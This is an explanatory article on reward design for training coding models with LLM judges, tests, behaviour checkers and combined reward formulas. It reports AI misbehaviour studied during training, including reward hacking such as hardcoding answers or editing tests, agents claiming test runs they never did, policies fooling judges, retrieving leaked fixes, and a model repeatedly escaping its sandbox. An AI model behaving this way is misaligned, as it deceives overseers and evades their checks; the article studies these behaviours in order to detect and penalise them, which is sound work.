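Narreddi's earlier reward had nine signals, including scores from zero to ten that clustered near zero. Training stalled at a reward of 0.65, and the flowers all looked much the same. The run with the new reward reached 0.65 three times faster and kept improving, and the programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. However, the two rewards measure different things, so a score of 0.65 is not equivalent across them. Narreddi also changed several parts of the reward at once, so the comparisons with the pool may explain only part of the improvement.

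In coding tasks, the gold patch could serve as a reference, but the wording of the judge's prompt matters. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge prompt for open-ended questions that describes one answer as a high-quality reference. The prompt also states that the model's own answer may be better, but the reference label may still make the judge less likely to prefer that answer. Developers also need to replace the references as the policy improves, because all the advantages are zero if every rollout in a group loses to them or every rollout wins.

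### Order bias

Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer patch A to patch B in 70% of calls, but the actual judge is 20 percentage points more likely to pick whichever patch comes first. It picks A in 90% of calls when A comes first and in 50% when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 70%, which cancels the bias. If the system always used one order, it would partly reward rollouts for their position in the prompt.

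Judging each pair of patches in both orders doesn't recover the information lost to order bias. If a judge always picks the first patch, every rollout gets a win rate of exactly 0.5, which doesn't harm the policy but wastes every call. A strong order bias can also make two patches look equal when one is clearly better, because the bias outweighs the difference in both orders.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 judges on code completion, requested edits and coding in a chat. One of its measures counts only verdicts that name the same winner when the order of the two pieces of code is swapped. The judges fell short of human agreement in all three settings. The paper also notes that models which score each piece of code separately have no order bias, so pointwise judging avoids that problem but brings ties and unstable scales.

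Fixed references make order bias easier to handle. If the rollout always comes first, the bias raises or lowers the whole group's win rate, and subtracting the group's average removes most of the effect. In a round robin, each rollout comes first in some comparisons and second in others, so the system has to balance the orders.

### What repeated calls can correct

A judge that picks with some randomness may give different answers to the same question, and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. If each call is right with probability $p$ and the calls err independently, the probability that a majority of five is right is

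$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is about 0.84. Three calls give 0.78 and nine give 0.90, so each further call brings less.

In practice, calls to the same model share many of their errors. Suppose another judge is also right 70% of the time, but in 20% of pairs something misleads it in every call, such as a confident comment that describes a fix the code doesn't contain. In the remaining pairs, each call is right 87.5% of the time. A majority of five calls is then right in 79% of all pairs, and extra calls can't raise this above 80%. Adding a different judge model might help with some of the misleading pairs, unless the same thing misleads it too.

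Extra votes can bring only a modest gain. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team built a judge that checks whether training tasks are sound, and compared its verdicts with human labels. They measured F1, which combines how many of the faults a judge finds with how often the faults it reports are real. With the Qwen-Max version, using five votes instead of three raised F1 by 3.4 points for checking whether the tests matched the instructions, but lowered it by 0.6 points for checking whether the instructions were clear.

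Random errors matter less over a whole training run, because the policy learns from thousands of groups and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The Qwen team saw a similar effect when it used a rubric judge to assess web pages made by eight models. Across 671 tasks, the judge's ranking of the models was close to the human one, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, even though it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. A preference that recurs in every group, such as a preference for long explanations, does not cancel out, because each update pushes the policy a little further in the same direction.

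A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between judging the same pair again and adding new opponents. Repeated calls reduce the randomness in one pair's result. A new opponent also averages out some randomness, because each verdict has its own random error, and it helps place the rollout within the group. New opponents are usually the better use of the budget until every pair has been judged in both orders.

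### When the verdicts form a cycle

A judge may prefer attempt A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can arise by chance or because the judge applies different standards to different pairs. For example, it might prefer A to B because A has a smaller diff, B to C because B has better tests, and C to A because C has clearer names.

In a simple cycle, where each of the three patches wins one match, all three have a win rate of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. This is reasonable when the judge has no consistent preference.

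In a knockout tournament, the draw decides the winner. If a fourth patch, D, loses to the other three, there are three possible first-round draws. If A meets B and C meets D, C beats A in the final. If A meets C and B meets D, B wins. If B meets C and A meets D, A wins. The policy would learn to prefer whichever patch the draw favoured. Repeating the tournament with new draws would spread the wins among A, B and C.

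*RRC* (2026) instead looks for the ranking that agrees with the most verdicts, known as the Kemeny rule. Suppose the judge votes five times on each pair of patches and prefers A to B by 4 to 1, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2. The order A, B, C agrees with 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 of the 15 votes, more than any other order. Counting wins is much simpler and gives the same order here, with win rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Sixteen rollouts have about 21 trillion possible orders, so finding the best one requires a clever search or an approximation. A bare ranking also doesn't show that the three patches were nearly equal.

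### Experiments with open-ended text

Researchers have tested these rewards mainly on writing tasks, which have no equivalent of a test suite. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on summaries, stories and general questions, using the same model as both writer and judge. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, then judged each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judge calls per prompt.

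Ou and colleagues call their scoring a Copeland method, after a voting system in which each candidate meets every other and is scored by the number of matches it wins. However, they count individual verdicts rather than matches, so a 4–0 win is worth more than a 3–1 win. They also divide each response's wins by all 24 verdicts in the group, although it takes part in only 12. This halves the rewards, to an average of 1/4, but the later division by the standard deviation cancels the effect.

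To stop the model from winning with longer answers, SERL ignores a comparison if the winner is more than about 20% longer or shorter than the loser. Within that range, a shorter winner earns more. A 900-word answer that beats a 1,000-word one earns 1.11 points, and a 1,100-word winner earns 0.91. The rule would suit code poorly, because correct patches for the same bug can differ greatly in length, and a patch outside the 20% range of all the others would earn nothing even if it were the best.

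The model also learns to judge, earning a reward of 1 for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking of the responses and −1 for each that disagrees. Since the ranking comes from the model's own verdicts, this rewards consistency rather than accuracy, and verdicts that all shared the same bias would still earn a reward of 1.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, training with SERL raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. The best of four other methods that train a model without outside feedback reached 54.7%. On story writing, GPT-4o showed almost no preference between SERL's output and Online-DPO's, choosing SERL's in 50.5% of cases.

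Yang and colleagues tested tournaments on long research reports. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote eight reports per question, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them against a rubric. The system shuffles the reports into small sets, and the judge picks the winners of each set. Winners earn a point and go on to the next round. The system repeats the tournament up to eight times, reshuffling the reports each time, and rescales the points so that the worst report gets 0 and the best gets 1.

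A tournament of eight reports needs seven calls with sets of two, or three calls with sets of four and two winners from each. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1.

| Reward | After one pass through the training data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
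| Round-robin win rate | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The model trained on one overall score per report eventually lost all its gains, while the model trained with the round-robin reward kept improving. This supports comparison over simple scoring. But GDPO, a variant of GRPO that processes several rewards separately, used pointwise scores and matched the round robin by the end of training. So part of the weakness of pointwise rewards seems to come from how the training algorithm combines them.

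The case for tournaments over round robins is weaker. Yang and colleagues report a 4.5-point advantage, but this compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single round-robin run. On average, the tournament settings were ahead by only about one point, and four of the ten scored below the round robin. Results also varied widely between similar settings. With sets of two, the final score was 47.8 for three tournaments per group and 55.0 for four. The setting with the highest score after two passes had scored only 41.2 after one.

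The saving in calls was also small. The best setting used 24 calls per group, compared with 28 for a round robin of eight. But each call contained four reports instead of two, so the judge read more text in total.

In these experiments, the model that judged attempts during training also judged the benchmark, so a policy that had only learned to write what that model rates highly would score well. Yang and colleagues report that the method also works with another judge and another policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the risk is real. Its policy, trained on round-robin win rates, did well on a benchmark by learning to write answers that fool judges.

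### What coding developers have disclosed

Cognition has published part of the reward behind its coding models. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the reward for a rollout is

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the rollout's cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the penalty for each level of reasoning effort. This formula has no term for comparing rollouts, although a judge could still have a part in deciding what counts as success. For SWE-2.1, Cognition attributes the improvement to a wider range of tasks and better control of rollout length, which had previously made training unstable.

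*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward from Xiaomi that does compare coding rollouts. The company used the method, called GAGAR, to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. It replaces the many pairwise calls with one long grading session per group. The policy makes 16 attempts at a task, the tests run, and a grader ranks the attempts that passed. The grader is an agent based on an earlier version of the larger MiMo model. It can read all the patches, rollouts and test results, explore the repository and run its own checks, and it must give evidence for any criticism.

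The grader scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The suitability of the approach counts for 30%, precision for 25%, keeping the change small for 20%, avoiding side effects for 15%, and consistency with the existing code for 10%. The weighted scores give a first ranking, which the grader can revise after comparing the patches, and patches can tie. The system then converts each patch's final rank into a factor between 0.2 and 1. Patches with major faults, such as an unrequested rewrite, get the lowest factors.

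Suppose four of the 16 rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout starts with an advantage of 0.75. If their factors are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, GAGAR multiplies each advantage by its factor and then scales all four up so they still add up to 3. The results are 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20, and the failing rollouts stay at −0.25. Even the worst passing patch keeps a positive advantage, so the policy still learns that solving the task is better than failing. With plain win rates, the weaker half of the passing patches would have negative advantages.

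GAGAR discards any group where every attempt passes before it does any grading, and its method would leave the advantages in such a group at zero anyway. The policy would therefore learn nothing from the four Amaranth rollouts in the earlier example, even though learning from such groups is one of the main reasons to compare attempts.

Grading a group takes about 600 seconds on average. An earlier version that used Claude Opus 5 as the grader took about 2,000 seconds. The training system grades finished groups while the policy is still working on other tasks, so some of the grading time doesn't delay training.

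Dong and colleagues compared GAGAR with training on test results alone, using MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters. After 28 steps, the model trained with GAGAR solved 62.2% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks that shares its name with the DeepSWE Verifier. The model trained on tests alone solved 50.2%, down from 58.5% at step 20. GAGAR's highest score was 63.4%, at step 44, about five points above the best reported score for training on tests alone. On SWE-bench Pro, training on tests alone levelled off at about 59%, while GAGAR reached 62.5% at step 52.

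The model trained with GAGAR also took fewer turns, averaging 112 per DeepSWE task at step 28, compared with 132 for the other model. To compare code quality, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rank patches for 30 tasks, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. Among patches that passed the tests, those from the GAGAR model had an average win rate of 69.8%. Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the grader in training, so this result shows that the GAGAR model learned what the grader rewarded, but not whether human maintainers would agree with the rankings.

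The ranking may not account for the whole improvement. The grader also acts as a behaviour checker by looking for solutions copied from leaked or outside sources and cancelling their reward, which could have helped keep training stable. Dong and colleagues did not compare GAGAR with a version in which the same grader scores each patch separately. Their results support adding an agent's judgement of quality to test results, but do not show how much of the gain comes from comparing the patches.

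## Taking away reward for unwanted behaviour

A grader that ranks whole rollouts does little to discourage any single unwanted behaviour. Suppose a rollout has the best patch in its group but ends with a message reporting tests that the agent never ran. It will probably win most of its comparisons, and the update will reinforce the false message along with the good patch. A behaviour checker can penalise the false message directly.

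### Building a checker

The developer first defines the behaviour, and the definition can greatly change how many rollouts are penalised. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat, and used GPT-5 to look for cheating in attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of the attempts for blatant cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code. Including heuristic solutions, which handle many test inputs but do not solve the general problem, raised the figure to 25.3%. A penalty based on the wider definition would apply to more than five times as many rollouts, some of them honest attempts at problems that were too hard.

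The developer then decides what evidence the checker receives. Some faults are visible in the submitted code, and others only in the record of how the agent worked. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts and had two LLM judges look for cheating. On one of the three tasks, the judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 41 runs. They based every one of these verdicts on the agent's steps, because the code alone did not show the cheating.

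*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that a judge can be far better at catching reward hacking when it sees the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. This reasoning can mislead a judge of quality, but it may still help a behaviour checker, at least until the policy learns to keep evidence of hacking out of it.

A short program can detect some behaviours. For example, it can find unfinished to-do items by going through the tool calls and listing every item still open at the end. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer. Detecting a false claim about tests requires an LLM checker, because agents can word the claim in many ways. The checker could receive the closing message and the log of commands, and answer YES or NO to the question "Does the message report a test run that does not appear in the log?" The developer then sets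 a threshold for how probable YES must be to flag the rollout. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

Rules are sometimes wrong too, usually because they don't account for context. One rule in EvilGenie flags any change to the test files. It caught a run in which Google's Gemini rewrote the testing script, but it also flagged several in which Gemini wrote a correct solution, passed the tests and then deleted the script, apparently to tidy up.

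A rule can also fail because other software changes the agent's output before the rule checks it. In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues ended a rollout with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed tool call, repeated a call or used up its budget. In a trial on 160 tasks, the reward climbed to 74.5% and then began to collapse. The program that interprets tool calls was repairing many malformed ones before the rule checked them, so rollouts containing them could still earn reward. When the team ran 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training frameworks, most of the calls were executed. Once the rule checked the model's raw output, the reward stopped collapsing and held at around 80%.

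The last decision is the size of the penalty. Suppose a habit raises the average reward by $b$, perhaps because it helps the agent pass tests. The checker catches a share $d$ of the rollouts with the habit, wrongly flags a share $f$ of those without it, and subtracts $\lambda$ for each flag. On average, training discourages the habit if

$$\lambda (d - f) > b$$

With $d = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the left side is 0.085. This is more than the gain from a habit that raises the chance of success by three percentage points, but less than the gain from one that raises it by ten.

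### Cursor's behaviour rewards

The Composer 2 report, from March 2026, describes how Cursor used such terms to train a commercial model. Cursor uses rewards for style and communication and a penalty for abandoned to-do items to make the model pleasant to work with. During training, the model began writing long reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal.

Cursor does not disclose which checks are rules and which are LLM judges, or how large the penalties are. The behaviours it names need different kinds of checker, and the table shows one plausible choice for each.

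| Behaviour | Evidence | Plausible checker |
|---|---|---|
| To-do items left unfinished | To-do tool calls | Rule that looks for open items at the end |
| Using only the terminal | All tool calls | Rule that measures the terminal's share of calls |
| Long reasoning in code comments | The diff | LLM, because a length limit would also flag useful comments |
| Poor communication | Messages to the user | LLM with written criteria |

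An agent may find halfway through a task that a to-do item is unnecessary, and a rule that accepts only completed items would penalise the agent for sensibly dropping it. The policy could also avoid the penalty by never creating a to-do list.

Cursor's report does not explain why the model began to reason in comments. The length penalty may have contributed. It weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately, so the model could have reduced the penalty by moving its reasoning into comments.

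These small penalties are one reason Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight rollouts all pass the tests and one loses 0.05 for an unfinished to-do item. Dividing would change that rollout's advantage from −0.044 to −2.65. A penalty of 0.5 would also give −2.65, so the size of the penalty would make no difference.

Cognition's engineers also saw their model shift towards using the terminal. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that terminal commands are more flexible than the search tools provided and let the model finish sooner. Users found the habit annoying because they had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. Training had also led the model to reason in loops, check its work excessively and make tool calls one at a time when it could have made them in parallel.

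Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that the finished model did all of this less. They credit part of the improvement to a length penalty, which lowers the reward for most of these habits without targeting any of them specifically. They also report that the model relied much less on the terminal, but they don't disclose how they achieved this.

Applied Compute used a narrower check when it trained a bug-finding model for the code editor Windsurf. Its reward calculation begins with an LLM judge that looks for reports combining two separate bugs. Cursor supplemented rewards with written feedback when training Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When the model made a wrong tool call, the training system could add text to its context suggesting better calls. This feedback shows the model what to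 do instead, whereas a penalty only makes the whole rollout less likely.

Cognition reports that while training SWE-2.1, it repeatedly ran a test in which the model tries to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, and that each success alerts the researchers. The model found new weaknesses four times, even though the team had already searched the sandbox for them. Alerting people makes sense here because penalising the model would not fix the sandbox.

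A developer who can make a behaviour impossible doesn't need to penalise it, and this also applies to copied solutions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that Cursor built to check whether a model had looked up a fix or worked it out. The agent found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted internet access.

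### Choosing a better step during the rollout

A penalty at the end of a rollout discourages its good steps as well as its bad ones. Huang and colleagues use a judge earlier, to keep bad steps out of the training data.

In one version of the method, the coding model proposes several actions at each turn. A judge uses the work so far and the gold patch to score each proposal from 0 to 4 on four rubrics. The rubrics cover following a set workflow (such as reproducing the bug and running tests), gaining useful information, planning from what the agent has already learned, and avoiding errors and loops. Each counts for 25% of the total. The system carries out the proposal with the highest total score and discards the others.

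The other version lets each candidate run for five or seven steps before the judge compares them in pairs. Longer segments differ more, so they are easier to rank, but unwanted behaviour can continue for several steps before the judge intervenes.

Huang and colleagues kept only rollouts that passed the tests and fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 of them. They then evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, where it had solved 28.0% of tasks before fine-tuning. The error column counts attempts with at least one avoidable error, such as opening a file that does not exist.

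| Selection of training rollouts | Tasks solved | Attempts with an error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests and judge, 3 actions per turn | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests and judge, 5 actions per turn | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests and judge, 3 segments of 7 steps | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Tests and judge, 3 segments of 5 steps | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

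The judge's choices improved both the agent's results and its working habits. But the judge had the gold patch, which reveals the files to change, so some of the gain may come from the judge steering the agent towards the answer.

In a second experiment, the judge helped improve a coding model that was already the better programmer, scoring 48.0% to the judge's 43%. Fine-tuning on rollouts that the judge had helped select raised the model's score to 50.6%, while fine-tuning on rollouts selected by tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. The share of attempts with errors did not fall this time. Huang and colleagues leave the use of these judgements as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

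### When most flags are wrong

Most of a checker's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. Suppose 2% of rollouts contain the unwanted behaviour, and the checker detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it flags 18 of the 20 that contain the behaviour and 49 of the 980 clean ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct.

If $p$ is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, the share of correct flags is

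$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The table shows this share for a checker that detects 90% of cases.

| Rollouts with the behaviour | Correct flags at 5% false alarms | Correct flags at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 97% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% |

These rates are realistic. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR study of GPT-5 that found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts, or 2.3%. By METR's figures, an LLM judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other attempts. At those rates, a judge would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 other attempts, so about 30% of its flags would be right.

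Training can still work with such a checker. With the figures above, a rollout with the behaviour loses $0.9\lambda$ on average and a clean one loses $0.05\lambda$, and this difference does not depend on how rare the behaviour is. Like other random judging errors, random false alarms largely cancel out over many groups, but they add noise. About 72% of groups of 16 contain no case of the behaviour, so any penalty in them is a mistake.

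False alarms are more harmful when they share a cause. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 flagged an honest solution as a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. A policy trained against a checker with that tendency could learn to avoid adjustable parameters.

Checking flagged rollouts with a second model can remove most of the false flags. If the second model has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags but only two or three of the 49 false ones. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 27% to 87%, with 67 extra calls per 1,000 rollouts. The gain is smaller if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

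As training makes a habit rarer, a larger share of the checker's flags are wrong. If the habit falls from 30% of rollouts to 2%, the share of correct flags falls from 89% to 27%, even though the checker has not changed. A developer who measured this share only at the start would trust later flags too much.

### How accurate checkers are before training

EvilGenie measured how well models detect cheating when no agent is being trained against those models. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard programming contest problems and gave each agent some of the tests in a folder, where it could read and edit them. An LLM judge then read the problem and the final code and classified the solution as cheating, heuristic or legitimate.

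Human reviewers confirmed 12 cases among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 missed two of them, both on a problem with an incorrect test, and raised false alarms on about 1% of the rest. On problems with correct tests, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes and GPT-5 made one, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases.

Hidden tests were a less reliable checker. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual input. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test.

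Twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the submissions that an automated method hadn't flagged, so the true number of misses may be higher. Contest solutions are also single short files, and Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark with tests that an agent can pass only by cheating, found judges substantially worse on SWE-bench's large codebases than on contest problems.

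BaitBench used longer runs, in which agents built models to predict values from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Prasad and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, giving them the final code, a record of the agent's work, and the public and hidden scores. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs.

Two judges can often agree by chance, especially when the behaviour is rare. If each flagged a random 2% of rollouts, they would agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.87 across BaitBench, but 0.52 on a task whose data contained no pattern to find. The judges agreed on 86% of those runs, but would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Claude flagged 12% of them and GPT-5.4 flagged 21%, because they differed on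 how large a gain had to be to count as more than luck. A more precise question might have removed some of that disagreement.

Two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human verdicts, mostly on difficult cases. After they set aside the unclear ones, each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 cases. The two judges agreed in 23 of those cases, but the human verdict differed from theirs in five of the 23. Both judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs.

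### One judge with many rules

A developer with ten unwanted behaviours can run ten checkers or give one judge a list of ten rules. The list is cheaper but can change the verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, found that judges are more lenient on a rule when it is part of a longer list.

In one example from Liao and colleagues, also described in their December blog post, a chatbot encourages a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it had the whole list of rules.

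The team tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each model judged every rule alone and again as part of the full list. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as one to be concise. But the judges also became more lenient on a rule requiring an agent to stay within the scope its user has agreed to.

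Liao and colleagues also compared the judge's overall verdict on a whole list of rules with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Some of this increase is expected, because more separate calls create more chances for a false alarm. If each call had a 2% chance of a random false alarm, 57 calls would flag 68% of clean conversations at least once. The comparison of verdicts on the same rule, judged alone and within the list, does not have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

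Greater leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. The study has no correct answers to compare with, and a judge may be too strict when it sees a rule alone. But Liao and colleagues cite a comparison by Pan et al. (2026) in which separate calls gave better judgements of rubric criteria than a single call.

Making the judge give a verdict on each rule before its overall verdict reduced conflicts for three models and increased them for two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own separate verdicts lowered its conflict rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. Two revised lists of rules, which stated priorities and exceptions explicitly, resolved the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4.0%.

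The study used chat conversations and did not test how these judges affect a model trained on their verdicts. Still, it gives developers a reason to use a separate checker for any behaviour they particularly want to stop. Ten checkers that each read the whole rollout would process about ten times as many tokens as one judge. The difference can be smaller, because simple rules can replace some checkers and others need only part of the rollout.

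False alarms also add up across separate checkers. If each of ten checkers wrongly flags 5% of clean rollouts, independently of the others, about 40% of clean rollouts receive at least one penalty. Each checker in a large set therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a checker used alone.

Developers need to measure the judge's accuracy with the same prompt they will use in training. This matters most when they add rules during a run, as Cursor did. If every rule is in one prompt, adding a new rule may make the judge miss more violations of the old ones, and behaviour that training had suppressed could return. Adding a separate checker for the new rule doesn't change the verdicts on the old ones.

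## Adding tests, judge scores and penalties into one reward

Each rollout gets separate scores from tests, a quality judge and several behaviour checkers, but the optimiser needs a single reward. The formula that combines the scores determines what the policy learns when they conflict.

### Sums, gates and caps

The simplest formula is a *weighted sum*. If $T$ is the test result (1 or 0), $J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1, $w$ is the judge's weight and $P$ is the total of any penalties, the reward is

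$$r = T + wJ - P$$

A *gate* counts the judge's score only if the tests pass:

$$r = T(1 + wJ) - P$$

A *cap* limits what the judge can add to some maximum $c$:

$$r = T + \min(wJ,\, c) - P$$

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the Amaranth task. Two rename the class properly, but one of them ends with a false report of a test run and loses 0.2. The third adds only the alias. The fourth is a tidy rename, but a typo stops the library from loading, and a judge that reads only the diff could miss it. The judge has a weight of 2, set high so that the parts of the reward conflict, and the cap is 0.5. The table gives each reward, with the advantage in brackets.

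| Rollout | Tests | Judge | Sum | Gate | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper rename | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 (+0.55) | 2.6 (+1.0) | 1.5 (+0.325) |
| Proper rename, false report | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 (+0.35) | 2.4 (+0.8) | 1.3 (+0.125) |
| Alias only | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 (−0.65) | 1.4 (−0.2) | 1.4 (+0.225) |
| Rename with a typo | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 (−0.25) | 0 (−1.6) | 0.5 (−0.675) |

When the scores are added, the broken patch earns a higher reward than the alias, which at least works. Penalties aside, this can happen only if the judge has more weight than the tests. The reward used with SWE-RM weighted them equally, so a finished attempt that failed the tests could never score higher than one that passed. Developers can give judges more weight than the tests without noticing, because five judges weighted 0.3 each have a combined weight of 1.5.

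The gate puts the broken patch last and keeps the judge's distinctions among the patches that pass. But it makes the policy depend more on the tests. A correct patch that an overly strict test rejects gets no credit for quality, and a group where every attempt fails gives the policy nothing to learn from, however much the attempts differ. Penalties should normally stay outside the gate, as in the formula above, because otherwise an agent that failed the task could lie about it without penalty.

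The cap limits how much the policy can gain by fooling the judge, since any score above 0.25 earns the same 0.5 here. It also shrinks real differences in quality. The alias is now only 0.1 behind the proper rename, so the 0.2 penalty pushes the rename with the false report below the alias. A developer who adds a cap therefore has to recheck the penalties. They can also combine a gate with a cap, so that the judge adds a limited amount and only to patches that pass.

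### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

When a secondary reward distracts the policy from the main task, lowering its weight may have little effect unless the cut is large. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

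They then added a gate so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them together. It performed well in the tournament experiments on research reports.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
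| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training on the sum made the model's answers shorter but less accurate. The gate recovered some or all of the lost accuracy but led to more overlong answers. It also made the effect of changing the length reward's weight more predictable. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the gate changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Neither reward came from an LLM judge, but style can have the same effect in a coding reward as length did here, because writing tidy code is often easier than fixing the bug.

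A secondary reward doesn't always need a gate. In another experiment, Nvidia's Liu and colleagues trained a model on programming problems and added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, while the share of test cases passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. Code has to run before it can pass a test, so this reward supported the main one.

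A gate can also depend on behaviour. Liu and colleagues at Snowflake, for example, give an attempt no reward after a malformed tool call. Their run with this gate did not start to collapse until the 42nd pass through 160 trial tasks. On the same tasks, two public training recipes reached a reward of about 70%, but one collapsed by the 11th pass and the other fell to 36% within two updates before recovering. The recipes also differed in other ways, so the gate may explain only part of this result.

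### How dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences

Weights and caps limit the judge's influence only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards, and GRPO does not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

The earlier example of an unfinished to-do item showed the effect. If one of eight correct rollouts loses only 0.02 for style, its advantage is −0.0175 without the division and still about −2.65 with it. In general, if one rollout in a group of $G$ loses any amount $\delta$ and the others tie, its advantage is

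$$A = \frac{-\delta\,(G-1)/G}{\delta\,\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

A rollout that fails the tests while the other seven pass also gets −2.65. Training would therefore discourage a small lapse in style as strongly as a failure to fix the bug.

Cursor says it leaves out the division in Composer 2 because, when every rollout in a group is equally correct, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". It also drops GRPO's adjustment for rollout length because that biases the policy towards certain lengths.

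The judge's weight cancels in the same way whenever the test results tie. Only the term $wJ$ then varies within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $w$, so a judge with a weight of 0.01 has as much influence as one with a weight of 1. About half of the rollouts in the Snowflake run described earlier were in such groups. A gate removes the judge's influence when every attempt fails, but not when every attempt passes.

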